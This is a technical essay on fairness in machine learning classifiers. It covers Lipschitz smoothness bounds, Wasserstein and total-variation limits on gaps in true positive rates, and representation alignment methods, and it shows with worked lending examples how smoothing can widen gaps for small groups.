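The theorem limits differences in the chance of acceptance, but most banks use a threshold instead of drawing lots, and a threshold can accept one person and reject another with a nearly equal score.

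A smooth score still limits how far apart the groups' scores can be. If the qualified members of two groups are a Wasserstein distance of W1 apart under the metric, their score distributions are at most L · W1 apart. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) show in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* that, for scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores equals the difference in their acceptance rates, averaged over all thresholds. They compare whole score distributions because lenders often choose a threshold only after the model is finished.

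Among qualified people, the difference in acceptance rates is the gap, so smoothness limits the average gap over all thresholds, but the bank uses only one threshold. A distance of 0.05 could mean a gap of 5 points at every threshold, or 50 points at a tenth of the thresholds and none at the rest. In the worst case, the scores of qualified people are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.55 in group A and between 0.45 and 0.50 in group B. The distance is still 0.05, but a bank with a threshold of 0.50 accepts every qualified person in group A and none in group B.

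This requires many people to have scores close to the threshold. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, rules out such crowding by assuming that the density of scores never exceeds some number C. If C is 2, for example, no tenth of the scale can contain more than 20% of a group's members. Zhao's result is about demographic parity, and its equivalent for qualified people is

gap ≤ 2 · √(C · L · W1).

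With L = 1, W1 = 0.05 and C = 2, the bound on the gap is 5 percentage points for a smooth chance of acceptance and about 63 percentage points for a hard threshold.

A graph of the gap at each threshold explains the square root. The area under the graph is the distance between the two groups' scores, which is at most L · W1. Suppose the gap is g at the bank's threshold. Moving the threshold by a small amount s can reduce the gap by at most C · s, because no more than that share of either group's qualified people have scores in between. The area under the graph therefore includes a triangle with height g and base 2g/C, whose area is g²/C. Since this cannot exceed L · W1,

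g ≤ √(C · L · W1).

This is half of Zhao's bound, or about 32 points with the same numbers. The density limit has to hold for both groups, but only near the threshold. The gap reaches 32 points if 32% of the qualified people in group A score just above the threshold, 32% of those in group B score just below it, each of these two sets of scores is spread evenly over about 0.16 of the scale, and everyone else's scores have the same distribution in both groups.

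A strong guarantee is hard to get because the bound shrinks only with the square root of W1. To lower even this tighter bound from 32 points to 5, the developer would have to cut W1 fortyfold, from 0.05 to 0.00125. If a model gives many people exactly the same score, as a small decision tree does, no finite C exists and the formula gives no guarantee.

A bank could get a better guarantee by using a lottery for applicants near the threshold. Suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0.4 to 100% at 0.6. The chance rises five times as fast as the score, so the bound is 5 · L · W1, or 25 points. Spreading the increase over half the scale lowers the bound to 10 points but leaves many more applicants' results to chance.

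### Why pulling everyone closer isn't enough

All these bounds depend on the product L · W1. A classifier can undo any rescaling of the representations, so an encoder that cuts W1 from 0.5 to 0.05 does not tighten the bounds if L rises from 1 to 10.

Ordinary training tends to restore the steepness, because the classifier still has to tell qualified people from unqualified ones. The pairing argument shows how steep it must be. Pairing qualified people in group A with unqualified people in the same group gives

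true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ L · D,

where D is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. In the applicant example, these rates are 80% and 10% for group A, so L · D must be at least 0.7. If the encoder put the qualified and unqualified people only 0.1 apart, L would have to be at least 7.

Combining the two inequalities shows that the bound on the gap, L · W1, can never be lower than

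(true positive rate − false positive rate) × W1/D.

Dividing every distance by ten leaves W1/D unchanged, so it doesn't improve the best possible guarantee. If the groups' qualified members are a tenth as far apart as qualified and unqualified people, the bound is at least 7 points for this classifier. To lower the bound without making the classifier less informative, an encoder has to bring the qualified members of both groups together while keeping them away from unqualified people. Methods that align the groups try to do this.

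A developer can also limit the classifier's steepness directly. Zhao does this by clipping the classifier's weights, which means cutting back any weight that grows past a set size. The classifier then cannot fully compensate when the encoder shrinks all distances. But if the encoder has also shrunk the difference between qualified and unqualified people, the limit makes the classifier less accurate.

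### A bound based on group averages

In *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026) derive a bound from simpler measurements than W1. Their method trains encoders on health data, such as the sound and images from a person's video blog. A second model then predicts a condition such as depression, so "qualified" here means having the condition. One version penalizes the squared distances between different people's representations.

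They assume that the second model computes a score w · z, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation z, and passes it through an S-shaped function to get a chance between 0 and 1. For the usual logistic function, the steepest slope is 1/4, so their bound for qualified people becomes

gap ≤ ¼ · (|m_A − m_B| + v_A + v_B).

Here m_A is the average score of group A's qualified members, v_A is the average distance of their scores from m_A, and m_B and v_B are the corresponding values for group B. The proof compares each group's acceptance rate with the chance of acceptance at its average score, then compares the two averages.

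The terms v_A and v_B are necessary because groups with equal average scores can have different true positive rates. Suppose that every qualified person in group A scores 1, and that in group B, half score −1 and half score 3. Both averages are 1, but the model accepts 73% of the qualified people in group A and 61% of those in group B. The gap is 12 points, and the bound is 50.

The same terms make the bound loose. If half of the qualified people in both groups scored −1 and half scored 3, the groups would be identical and the gap would be zero. The bound would be ¼ · (0 + 2 + 2), or 100 points, which is the largest gap possible. The transport bound, using the same slope of 1/4, would be zero. The transport bound on the scores is never looser than the one based on averages. One way to turn group A's scores into group B's is to move everyone to group A's average, shift them all to group B's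 average, and then spread them out again. This takes an average movement of |m_A − m_B| + v_A + v_B, so the smallest average movement that turns one group's scores into the other's cannot be larger than that.

In return, averages are easy to estimate, and Cheong and colleagues can link them to the quantity that training reduces. Let I be the average squared distance between the representations of two randomly chosen qualified people, and p the share of qualified people who belong to group A. They prove that the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is at most

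I / (2p(1 − p)).

If both groups have the same number of qualified people, this is 2 · I. If group B has only 5% of the qualified people, it is more than 10 · I. A small group can therefore remain far from the rest even when the average distance between people is small.

Linking the average representations to the average scores also requires a limit on w, as rescaling showed. Cheong and colleagues point to weight decay, a standard penalty of (λ/2) · ‖w‖² on the weights. The weights that minimize the total loss can't be so large that their penalty alone exceeds the loss of a model with all weights at zero. With log loss and λ = 0.01, this limits the length of w to about 12, so the chance can rise by at most 3 per unit of distance. If the qualified members of the two groups were 0.05 apart, the transport bound would be about 15 points.

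But training cannot bring the bound based on averages down to zero. FairSSL also penalizes representations with too little variation, because the encoder could otherwise give everyone the same vector. Cheong and colleagues prove that if each coordinate keeps enough variation and the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated, v_A + v_B stays above a positive minimum for any model that uses the representation. The bound therefore cannot rule out a gap, even if the groups are identical.

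### When the groups are far apart

Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that constraints of this kind can reduce disparities when groups "occupy well-separated regions of the feature space", and they list work by Dwork and colleagues as an example of this reasoning. The theorem supports the opposite conclusion, because the bound grows with the distance between the groups. They also mention disparities that arise mainly from local inconsistencies. The theorem supports them in this case, because making a model smoother limits how differently it can treat nearby members of two groups.

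Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which the groups are far apart. In a population of 1,000, a minority has 100 members. The metric divides everyone by credit score into two sets, and people are very close to others in their own set and very far from those in the other. The lower set contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, while the higher set contains 10 and 810. A lender shows everyone in the higher set a better loan offer than everyone in the lower set. Similar people get the same offer, but 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority see the better one. If the sets are a distance of 1 apart and distances within them are negligible, W1 between the groups is 0.8, which matches the gap of 80 percentage points between the groups.

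The gap among qualified people can be almost as large. Suppose 90% of the higher set and 50% of the lower set would repay. The lender gives the better offer to 729 of the 774 qualified people in the majority, or 94%, but only 9 of the 54 in the minority, or 17%. The gap is about 77.5 points, even though the lender follows the smoothness rule exactly.

A strong enough penalty would still narrow this gap, but only by making the offers almost unrelated to credit, so the lender could hardly use what it knows about who will repay. With L = 0.1, people in the higher set would be at most 10 percentage points more likely to get the better offer than people in the lower set, and the gap would be at most 8 points.

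Zhao draws a similar conclusion from a bound on the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. Individual fairness helps equalize those errors when the groups are similar, but learning a suitable representation matters more when they are disjoint. For separated groups, Dwork and colleagues propose keeping the smoothness rule within each group, relaxing it between groups, and directly requiring equal acceptance rates. Their method requires knowing each person's group.

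## Is it enough to make the qualified members of both groups look alike?

A developer who knows everyone's group and true outcome can also train the encoder to give the qualified members of both groups the same distribution of representations. This approach, conditional alignment, reduces the distance between the groups without changing the classifier's slope. If the match is exact, every classifier that uses only the representation has no gap in true positive rates, however steep it is. Real encoders match the groups only approximately, so the developer needs to know how large a gap an imperfect match permits.

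### A bound that doesn't need smoothness

Suppose an encoder places each qualified applicant in one of three regions:

| Region | Qualified members of group A | Qualified members of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |

A bank that accepts only region 1 has a gap of 20 percentage points. Accepting regions 1 and 2 gives a gap of 10, and no other choice gives more than 20. The total variation distance, TV, is this largest possible difference, here 0.2. For two densities p and q it is

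TV = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

which in the example is half of 20 + 10 + 10 points.

The bound on the gap follows from the definition. A classifier with a threshold accepts everyone whose vector lies in some region, and its gap is the difference between the shares of the two groups' qualified members in that region. Therefore

gap ≤ TV.

Choosing among such classifiers at random can't push the gap in true positive rates above the bound, because it only averages their rates. Further processing can't either, because no later step can increase the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses the same fact for whole groups. Dividing every vector by 100 shrinks the Wasserstein distance (W1) but doesn't change TV.

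TV, however, does not measure how close people are. In the earlier example where the two groups' qualified members score just above and just below 0.50, W1 is only 0.05 but TV is 1, its maximum. A small W1 limits the gap only if the classifier is smooth, while a small TV limits it for any classifier but requires the groups to overlap. Adding noise to the representations makes nearby vectors overlap, so a small W1 can then give a small TV.

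TV also determines how well an adversary, a second model that guesses people's group, can do. If the adversary sees equal numbers of qualified people from each group, its best possible accuracy is

½ · (1 + TV),

a formula that Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, use to test representations. In the example, the best adversary guesses A for region 1 and B for the rest, and is right 60% of the time. If no adversary could beat 55%, no classifier could have a gap above 10 points.

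Researchers can only try particular adversaries, and a weak one makes TV look smaller than it is. Sinigaglia and colleagues tested several methods on the Adult income data. A logistic regression guessed people's sex from one earlier method's representations with 69% accuracy, and a deep network did so with 85%. The logistic regression's accuracy suggests a TV of about 0.39, but the deep network's shows that it is at least 0.70.

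### Aligning whole groups is different

Those tests covered everyone, qualified or not, as do many alignment methods. If the whole groups have the same distribution of representations, any classifier that uses only those representations accepts both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. In the applicant example, a bank that accepts 35% of each group, as accurately as possible, accepts 70% of the qualified people in group A and all of those in group B. The gap in true positive rates grows from 20 points to 30 and now favors group B.

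Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its base rate. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2 and both groups have acceptance rate r, the error rates are at least |0.5 − r| and |0.2 − r|, which add up to at least 0.3. The bank that accepts 35% of each group reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 15% in each.

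The classifier could reach the same minimum in other ways. If it accepted 20% of each group, it would accept 40% of the qualified people in group A and all of those in group B, a gap of 60 points. If it accepted 50% of each group, it would accept every qualified person in both, and the gap would be zero. The two groups' error rates add up to 30% in each case. Aligning whole groups therefore does not determine the gap, even if the classifier is as accurate as the alignment allows.

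Zhao and Gordon observed the loss of accuracy on the Adult data, where 31% of men and 11% of women earn over $50,000. They trained a network against an adversary that guessed sex. At the strongest setting, the difference in acceptance rates fell from 18.9 points to 2.8, while the sum of the two error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. A weaker setting cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the sum to only 29.5%, so most of the added error came from reducing the difference by the last 0.4 points.

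Conditional alignment isn't subject to this theorem. An encoder that sent every qualified person to 1 and everyone else to 0 would align the qualified members perfectly and lose no accuracy. The labels are available in training, but the encoder has to predict from the data whether a new applicant is qualified. Suppose it sends 80% of the qualified people in group A to 1, but only 60% of those in group B. TV is then 0.2, and a bank that accepts everyone sent to 1 is back to its original 20-point gap. If the data predict less well for one group, alignment on the training examples may not carry over to new people.

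### Three ways to align representations

The adversarial method trains two models against each other. The adversary learns to guess group from the representations of qualified people, and the encoder then changes to make guessing harder. In each round the encoder minimizes

prediction loss − λ × the adversary's loss,

where λ sets the weight on alignment. To aim at equalized odds, the developer also trains an adversary on the unqualified. An encoder can learn to fool the adversary it trains against while a stronger one would still succeed, and the competition can make training unstable.

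A distance penalty replaces the adversary with a formula. Sinigaglia and colleagues use the characteristic function, the average of e^(i·t·z) over a group's representations z, which fully determines their distribution. They draw random values of t and penalize the distance between each group's function and that of a standard normal distribution, since two groups that both match the normal distribution also match each other. On the Adult dataset, the resulting classifier was 85.0% accurate, and a deep adversary guessed sex with 57% accuracy.

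The penalty compares whole groups. A conditional version would apply it separately to qualified and unqualified people, with a different target for each, since a shared target would erase the information the classifier needs to tell them apart.

They also propose a penalty that takes less compute and matches only each coordinate's average and variance. They prove that if the averages are equal, the best logistic regression for predicting group gives the representation zero weight. This does not limit the gap in true positive rates for a classifier trained on another task. Suppose half of the qualified people in group A score −1 and half score 1, while in group B three quarters score 0, an eighth score −2 and an eighth score 2. Both groups have average 0 and variance 1, so a logistic regression cannot predict group from the score. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts 50% of the qualified people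 in group A and 12.5% of those in group B.

Contrastive learning works with pairs of people. A common version minimizes, for each person i and each person j with the same outcome,

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s measures how similar two vectors are, k runs over everyone else in the batch, and τ controls how much the closest people count. The loss falls as i moves toward people with the same outcome and away from the rest. This version needs no group labels, though fairness researchers often add a term that does.

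Without such a term, the qualified members of the two groups could form two tight clusters side by side, which an adversary could separate perfectly. The total variation distance (TV) would be 1, but the gap in true positive rates could still be zero if both clusters were well above the threshold. Any guarantee of a small gap would again have to come from smoothness.

### How much the gap fell

*SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019) describes an early adversarial method that worked well on photographs. It starts with a network trained to recognize faces and adds layers that remove information about gender. A detector learns to guess gender from each layer's output, and training changes the layer until the detector gives every face about the same chance of being male. The detector then trains again on the new output, and another layer removes the gender information it still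 detects.

They tested this on two tasks, recognizing faces labeled "attractive" and smiles. They skewed the 40,000 training photographs so that women made up 70% of the positive examples and men made up 70% of the negative ones. The 4,000 test photographs were split evenly between men and women.

| Task | True positive rate before: women / men | After: women / men | Reported gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
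| Attractive | 92.6% / 62.6% | 81.4% / 87.5% | 30.1 → 6.8 points | 74.3% → 77.7% |
| Smiling | 93.8% / 79.3% | 90.9% / 84.9% | 14.5 → 6.0 points | 87.5% → 88.4% |

For attractiveness, the listed rates imply a final gap of 6.1 points rather than 6.8, with men having the higher rate. The women's rate fell by 11 points, so part of the gap closed because the classifier recognized fewer of the women labeled attractive. Accuracy probably rose because the method undid some of the artificial skew, and rebalancing the photographs alone might have done the same. Morales and colleagues also hid gender in every face, not only in the positive examples, so the experiment supports adversarial training in general more than conditional alignment.

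Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, penalize statistical dependence instead. They train a model to predict group from a text, freeze it, and then train the main classifier together with a third network. This network compares pairs of hidden vectors, one from the classifier and one from the group model. In real pairs both vectors come from the same text, and in shuffled pairs they come from different texts. If the classifier's vector carries no information about the group model's vector, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so the penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

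They prove that the same measure, applied to the final decisions about people who share a true outcome, is zero exactly when those people receive positive decisions at the same rate in every group. In training, they apply it to hidden vectors instead of yes-or-no decisions. A low penalty then limits how much the decisions depend on group only if most predictions are far from the decision boundary, which is also the condition that makes a hard threshold safe.

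Their tests use the happy and sad tweets from Shen and colleagues' experiment and a set of short biographies from 28 occupations, grouped by sex. Both papers combine the gaps for different labels by taking the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 5 and 15 points give 11.2, while their plain average is 10. With two labels, this measure also covers people whose true outcome is negative, which makes it closer to equalized odds.

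On the tweets, the penalty cut the gap from 38.8 to 8.6 points and raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.2%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 14.9 to 11.0 points and accuracy hardly changed. Leteno and colleagues also tried a version aimed at equal opportunity, which applied the penalty only to examples that the model had classified correctly. It did no better, with gaps of 9.0 points on the tweets and 11.0 on the biographies.

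The method needs few group labels. For the biographies, labels on 1% of the training set were enough to train a group model that predicted sex with 99% accuracy. A group model trained on 8,640 synthetic sentences from another dataset did almost as well, leaving a gap of 11.1 points. When the group model was right only 75% of the time, the gap was 13.2 points. A better starting representation helped less than the penalty did. With vectors from a much newer language model, ordinary training left a gap of 13.9 points on the biographies, and the penalty reduced it to 10.0.

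### Does hiding group information predict a smaller gap?

If nobody could guess group better than chance from the representations of qualified people, there would be no gap. But making group harder to guess doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Researchers call an adversary's accuracy at guessing group "leakage", and some treat it as a measure of fairness in itself. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) ranks methods by a combined score in which accuracy has a weight of one half, the gap a quarter and two kinds of leakage the remaining quarter, so a method can improve its score by reducing leakage without narrowing the gap.

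Leteno and colleagues list both quantities for a range of text classifiers. Most of the figures for other methods come from a second 2022 paper by Shen and coauthors.

| Method | Tweets: gap | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: gap | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Dependence penalty | 8.6 | 86.9% | 11.0 | 96.5% |
| Contrastive, demographic parity version | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
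| Contrastive, equal opportunity version | 15.9 | 80.1% | 14.8 | 84.9% |
| Gate, with balanced training | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |

On the biographies, the contrastive method that hid sex best had the largest gap, while Gate revealed sex completely and had the smallest. Gate also retrained the underlying language model, which may explain part of its advantage. The equal opportunity version, the closest of these to conditional alignment, barely changed the gap on the biographies. On the tweets it reduced the gap a lot, but less than the demographic parity version did.

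The same thing happens within a single method. When Leteno and colleagues increased the weight of their penalty a hundredfold on the biographies, leakage fell from 96.7% to 77.7%, but the gap rose from 11.0 to 12.1 points. On the tweets, the gap shrank from 8.6 to 5.3 points, but accuracy fell by more than 7 points. They cite the second Shen paper for the conclusion that removing group information from representations does not guarantee that predictions are independent of group.

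The TV bound only limits how large the gap can be. High leakage doesn't imply a gap, because a classifier can ignore group information in its representation. Partly hiding that information also guarantees very little. If the groups are equal in size, an adversary with 76.3% accuracy shows that TV is at least 0.53, so the bound can't guarantee a gap below 53 points, and every gap in the table is already far smaller than that.

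Even leakage close to chance doesn't guarantee a small gap if the test mixes people with different outcomes. On the tweets, leakage of 54.2% would correspond to a bound of about 8 points, but the gap was 11.9 points. With a gap that large, an adversary could guess group from the classifier's decisions alone with about 56% accuracy for at least one of the two sentiments.

### New people, new tasks and wrong labels

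A representation that meets a fairness limit during development can exceed it on new data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* compares six earlier methods under a limit on the difference in acceptance rates. Four of them could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data for the same task. The paper's method sets aside some training data, trains an adversary on the rest, and uses the set-aside data to calculate a confidence bound on the largest difference the adversary can produce. If the bound is above the developer's limit, the method returns no representation. Over 20 training runs per setting, its representations stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time.

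The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible. The same procedure works for equal opportunity if the developer applies it only to qualified people, but this leaves much less data. With the paper's split of the Adult data, roughly 100 high-earning women would remain for the test, which is usually too few to confirm a limit as tight as 4 points.

A company that releases one representation for many uses has a harder problem. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) consider two different tasks on the same population, where the groups' base rates differ for at least one task. They prove that no representation can both allow perfect prediction for the two tasks and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

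A similar argument limits equal opportunity on its own. Suppose the loan applicants also apply to a university, from which 60% of group A and 40% of group B would graduate. If a representation identifies both repayers and graduates perfectly, the bank could use it to lend only to future graduates. Repayers in both groups would then get loans at the same rate only if the same share c of repayers in each group would graduate. Likewise, if the university admits only future repayers, graduates in both groups would be admitted at the same rate only if the same share k of graduates in each group would repay. People who would do both then make up 0.5c = 0.6k of group A and 0.2c = 0.4k of group B. Both equations can hold only if c and k are zero, meaning nobody would both repay and graduate.

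An encoder aligned for loans alone avoids this conflict, but only for applicants like those it was trained on. For example, an encoder that separates nurses from builders aligns the groups when half of the qualified people in each are nurses, but not when most of next year's qualified applicants from group B are builders. Lechner and colleagues also show that two sets of features can each be perfectly safe alone but permit severe unfairness together. A bank that adds its own data to an aligned representation may therefore undo the alignment.

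Conditional alignment also depends on accurate records, because it aligns only the people recorded as qualified. Suppose again that 100 good borrowers in group B appear in the data as defaulters. An encoder could align group B's 200 recorded good borrowers perfectly with those in group A, so that the classifier accepts 80% of each and the measured gap is zero. If, as before, it accepts only 20 of the 100 mislabeled borrowers, group B's real true positive rate is 180/300, or 60%, and the real gap is 20 points.

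## How can smoothing leave the gap in place or widen it?

A developer without group labels cannot align the groups and has to rely on smoothness. Smoothness guarantees a small gap only if the groups' qualified members are already close under the metric. If they are far apart, a perfectly smooth model can accept qualified members of each group at very different rates, as in the example of the lender with two loan offers. Making a model smoother can also create a gap where there was none.

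### Metrics that preserve unequal measurements

Suppose good borrowers in both groups have a true creditworthiness of 0.8. The bank's records leave out rent payments, which make up most of the credit history of people in group B, so good borrowers in that group have a recorded creditworthiness of 0.6. If each applicant's chance of a loan equals their recorded creditworthiness, the bank accepts 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 60% of those in group B. Under a metric that compares recorded figures, the two sets of borrowers are 0.2 apart, so the bank follows the smoothness rule exactly even though its true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points.

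This metric also prevents the bank from correcting the error. Some people in group A have an accurate recorded figure of 0.6, and the metric puts them at distance 0 from group B's good borrowers, so the bank can't raise the good borrowers' chances without raising theirs too. It could close the gap only by treating 0.6 and 0.8 the same for everybody.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that individual fairness on its own can perpetuate inequality if the metric reflects historical bias. Binns (2019) gives a hypothetical example of such bias in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, where bank clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so women have worse records for the same behavior.

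Even an accurate measurement can mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose less talented ones go into finance, with the reverse true in the rest of the population. Suppose 80% of the minority's talented people study engineering and 20% study finance, and the majority's figures are the reverse. An employer who hires every finance graduate and nobody else accepts 20% of the minority's talented people and 80% of the majority's. The gap in true positive rates is 60 points, even though everyone with the same degree gets the same decision. To compare people by talent, the metric would have to take into account both a person's degree and their group.

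### A smoother classifier with a wider gap

In those examples the gap comes from the metric. Smoothing can also create one when the original classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose 900 applicants have these positions on a scale of creditworthiness:

| Applicants | Position | Steep classifier | Average label within 0.1 | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 qualified, group A | 0.90 | Accept | 1.00 | Accept |
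| 100 qualified, group B | 0.50 | Accept | 0.25 | Reject |
| 300 unqualified, group A | 0.45 | Reject | 0.25 | Reject |

The steep classifier accepts everyone above 0.475, so it accepts exactly the qualified people and has no gap. But its output changes completely between 0.45 and 0.50, and a developer might find that too abrupt for such similar people. Suppose the developer instead gives each person the average label of everyone within 0.1 of them, counting qualified people as 1 and unqualified people as 0. Around 0.50 there are 100 qualified people and 300 unqualified people, so the average is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank now rejects every qualified person in group B and still accepts every qualified person in group A, which makes the gap 100 points.

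The new scores are much smoother. The steep classifier goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.05, so L is 20, while the steepest change in the averaged scores is 0.75 over a distance of 0.40, so L is about 1.9. The qualified members of the two groups are 0.40 apart, so for a bank that uses the scores as chances of acceptance, the bound L · W1 falls from 800 points, which guarantees nothing, to 75 points. Its actual gap rises from zero to 75 points, and the hard threshold raises it to 100. This is consistent with the theorem, because the original gap was far below the bound and could rise while the bound fell.

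Every applicant from group B is qualified, compared with 62.5% of those from group A, so low base rates don't explain the result. Overall accuracy falls only from 100% to 89%, so a developer who checked nothing else might accept the change.

More smoothing does not always widen the gap. If the developer averages over a distance of less than 0.05, no score changes and the gap stays at zero. If the distance is 0.5, the gap is also zero, because everybody gets the same score of 0.67 and the bank accepts all 900 people, including the 300 who will default.

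A training penalty changes the scores more gradually. Suppose training minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared difference in score between each pair of people within 0.1 of each other. Each qualified person in group B has 300 unqualified neighbors, while each of those neighbors has only 100 qualified neighbors, so as λ grows, group B's scores fall three times as far as the unqualified people's scores rise. When group B's scores have fallen from 1 to 0.50, the unqualified people's scores have risen only from 0 to 0.17. With slightly more smoothing, all of group B falls below the threshold. The bank could still separate the two sets by lowering its threshold to 0.3 for everyone. Full averaging removes that option because it gives both sets the same score.

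The effect also depends on the method of smoothing. Randomized smoothing, which LASSI uses for its certificates, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each person. It would do no harm in this example, because more than half of the noisy copies of a person at 0.50 stay above 0.475.

Smoothing harms people whose region of acceptance is surrounded by rejection. If the classifier accepts only people between 0.45 and 0.55, most noisy copies of even someone in the middle are rejected once the noise has a standard deviation above 0.074. With 100 features, a ball-shaped region of radius 0.05 disappears at a standard deviation of about 0.005, because the noise in every feature adds up.

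*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this shrinkage mathematically and shows that it makes accuracy unequal between classes, as it did for cats and ships in the paper's image tests. The paper also shows that training on noisy data doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the effect a "serious fairness issue" and gives it as a reason to use less noise. Both papers compare kinds of image, not groups of people, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it affects a protected group.

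### Why small groups are most exposed

If group B has n qualified people at 0.50, the averaged score there is n/(n + 300), so they pass the threshold only if n is at least 300. At 0.60, they would be too far from the unqualified people for the averaging to affect them, and even ten of them would keep a score of 1. A group is therefore most at risk when it is small and its qualified members are close to unqualified people.

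These two conditions can easily occur together. A developer who chooses features that predict well for most applicants may leave out the features that identify good borrowers in a small group. Those borrowers then get middling scores, close to the scores of majority-group applicants who will default.

Standard precautions against overfitting can have the same effect as averaging. A decision tree, for example, sorts people into ever smaller sets, and developers usually prune the smallest branches because patterns in them are unreliable. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), pruning merges small groups into larger ones and replaces the small groups' patterns with the majority's. In all three of the paper's benchmark datasets, sets made up of minority members were more likely to be among the smallest.

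Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, varied the strength of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. They tested decision trees, gradient boosting, neural networks and logistic regression. Stronger regularization made the models underestimate how often members of a small minority had the good outcome. Adding random noise to the numerical features also increased this underestimation.

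Underestimation limits the true positive rate a group can have, though it isn't the same as a gap in those rates. If a model accepts only 60 people from a group with 100 qualified members, the group's true positive rate cannot exceed 60%. These findings also help explain the warning in the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that consistency alone could worsen disparities because a uniform requirement may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than for others.

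Averaging can still be useful when a group is small, because its results may be due to luck. If the data had only four people from group B at 0.50, all of them qualified, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of qualified people would extend down to about 40%. With 100 out of 100, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the averaging treats both cases the same way. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* recommends Bayesian inference, which accounts for how uncertain each small group's estimate is.

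### Equal scores, different outcomes

After full averaging in the example with 900 applicants, the bank could make every decision correct again and close the gap by using a threshold of 0.2 for group B and 0.5 for group A. But group B's qualified members and group A's unqualified members all score 0.25, so the bank would accept 100 people and refuse 300 others with the same score based only on their group.

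Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, discuss the same conflict in risk scores for defendants. With separate thresholds for each group instead of a single one, people with equal scores can be treated differently. They propose allowing a small difference between groups' false negative rates. This can reduce the conflict, because the thresholds can be closer together and fewer people have scores between them.

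Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a general version of the argument. Suppose a bank adjusts its scores as little as possible until both groups have the same distribution. If the distributions differed at first, the adjustment has to depend on group, so two people with the same original score can end up with different ones. Because the distance between their original scores was 0, the adjustment then violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant.

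Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a formal version for demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. In one of their examples, a college predicts applicants' grades from a test score and wants the predictions to have the same distribution for men and women. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and men's predicted grades are 0.2 higher at every rank within their group. The most accurate way to equalize the distributions is to give men and women of the same rank the average of their predictions, which lowers every man's by 0.1 and raises every woman's by 0.1. A man and a woman who both had predictions of 3.4 now have 3.3 and 3.5.

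Going halfway would give them 3.35 and 3.45, which still violates the rule. Xu and Strohmer show that, under mild assumptions, every such compromise between accuracy and demographic parity violates the rule for any Lipschitz constant, unless the groups' original predictions already had the same distribution. The result does not cover useless solutions, such as giving everybody the same prediction, which satisfy both the rule and demographic parity.

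A looser version of individual fairness can be compatible with demographic parity. It requires only that people less than ε apart get results less than δ apart, so identical people can get slightly different results. In the college example, people whose predictions were within 0.05 of each other end up at most 0.25 apart after the full adjustment, so the adjustment meets this requirement with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3.

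These results do not carry over directly to equal opportunity, which compares each group's average chance of approval among qualified people instead of whole distributions. Suppose every qualified person in group A scores 0.7, while half of those in group B score 0.6 and half score 0.8. If a bank approves scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with chances of 40%, 60% and 80%, the true positive rate is 60% in both groups. The bank treats equal scores alike, and L is only 2.

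The conflict returns if, whatever the cut-off, a larger share of qualified members scores above it in one group than in the other. Any rule that ignores group and never lowers a person's chance of being accepted as their score rises will then favor the higher-scoring group's qualified members, unless it gives everyone the same chance.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, find that the lottery Hardt and colleagues use to satisfy equalized odds can give people in the same group chances of a loan that don't match their risk of default. When the lottery is applied to the 2003 credit data, white borrowers with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. At 24.5 the chance drops to zero, although the risk of default is only 1.03 times as high as at 25. Black borrowers in the lottery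 have a 97.2% chance, which no white borrower can get. Small and colleagues propose a further criterion, equalized individual odds, which requires every chance available in one group to be available in the others.

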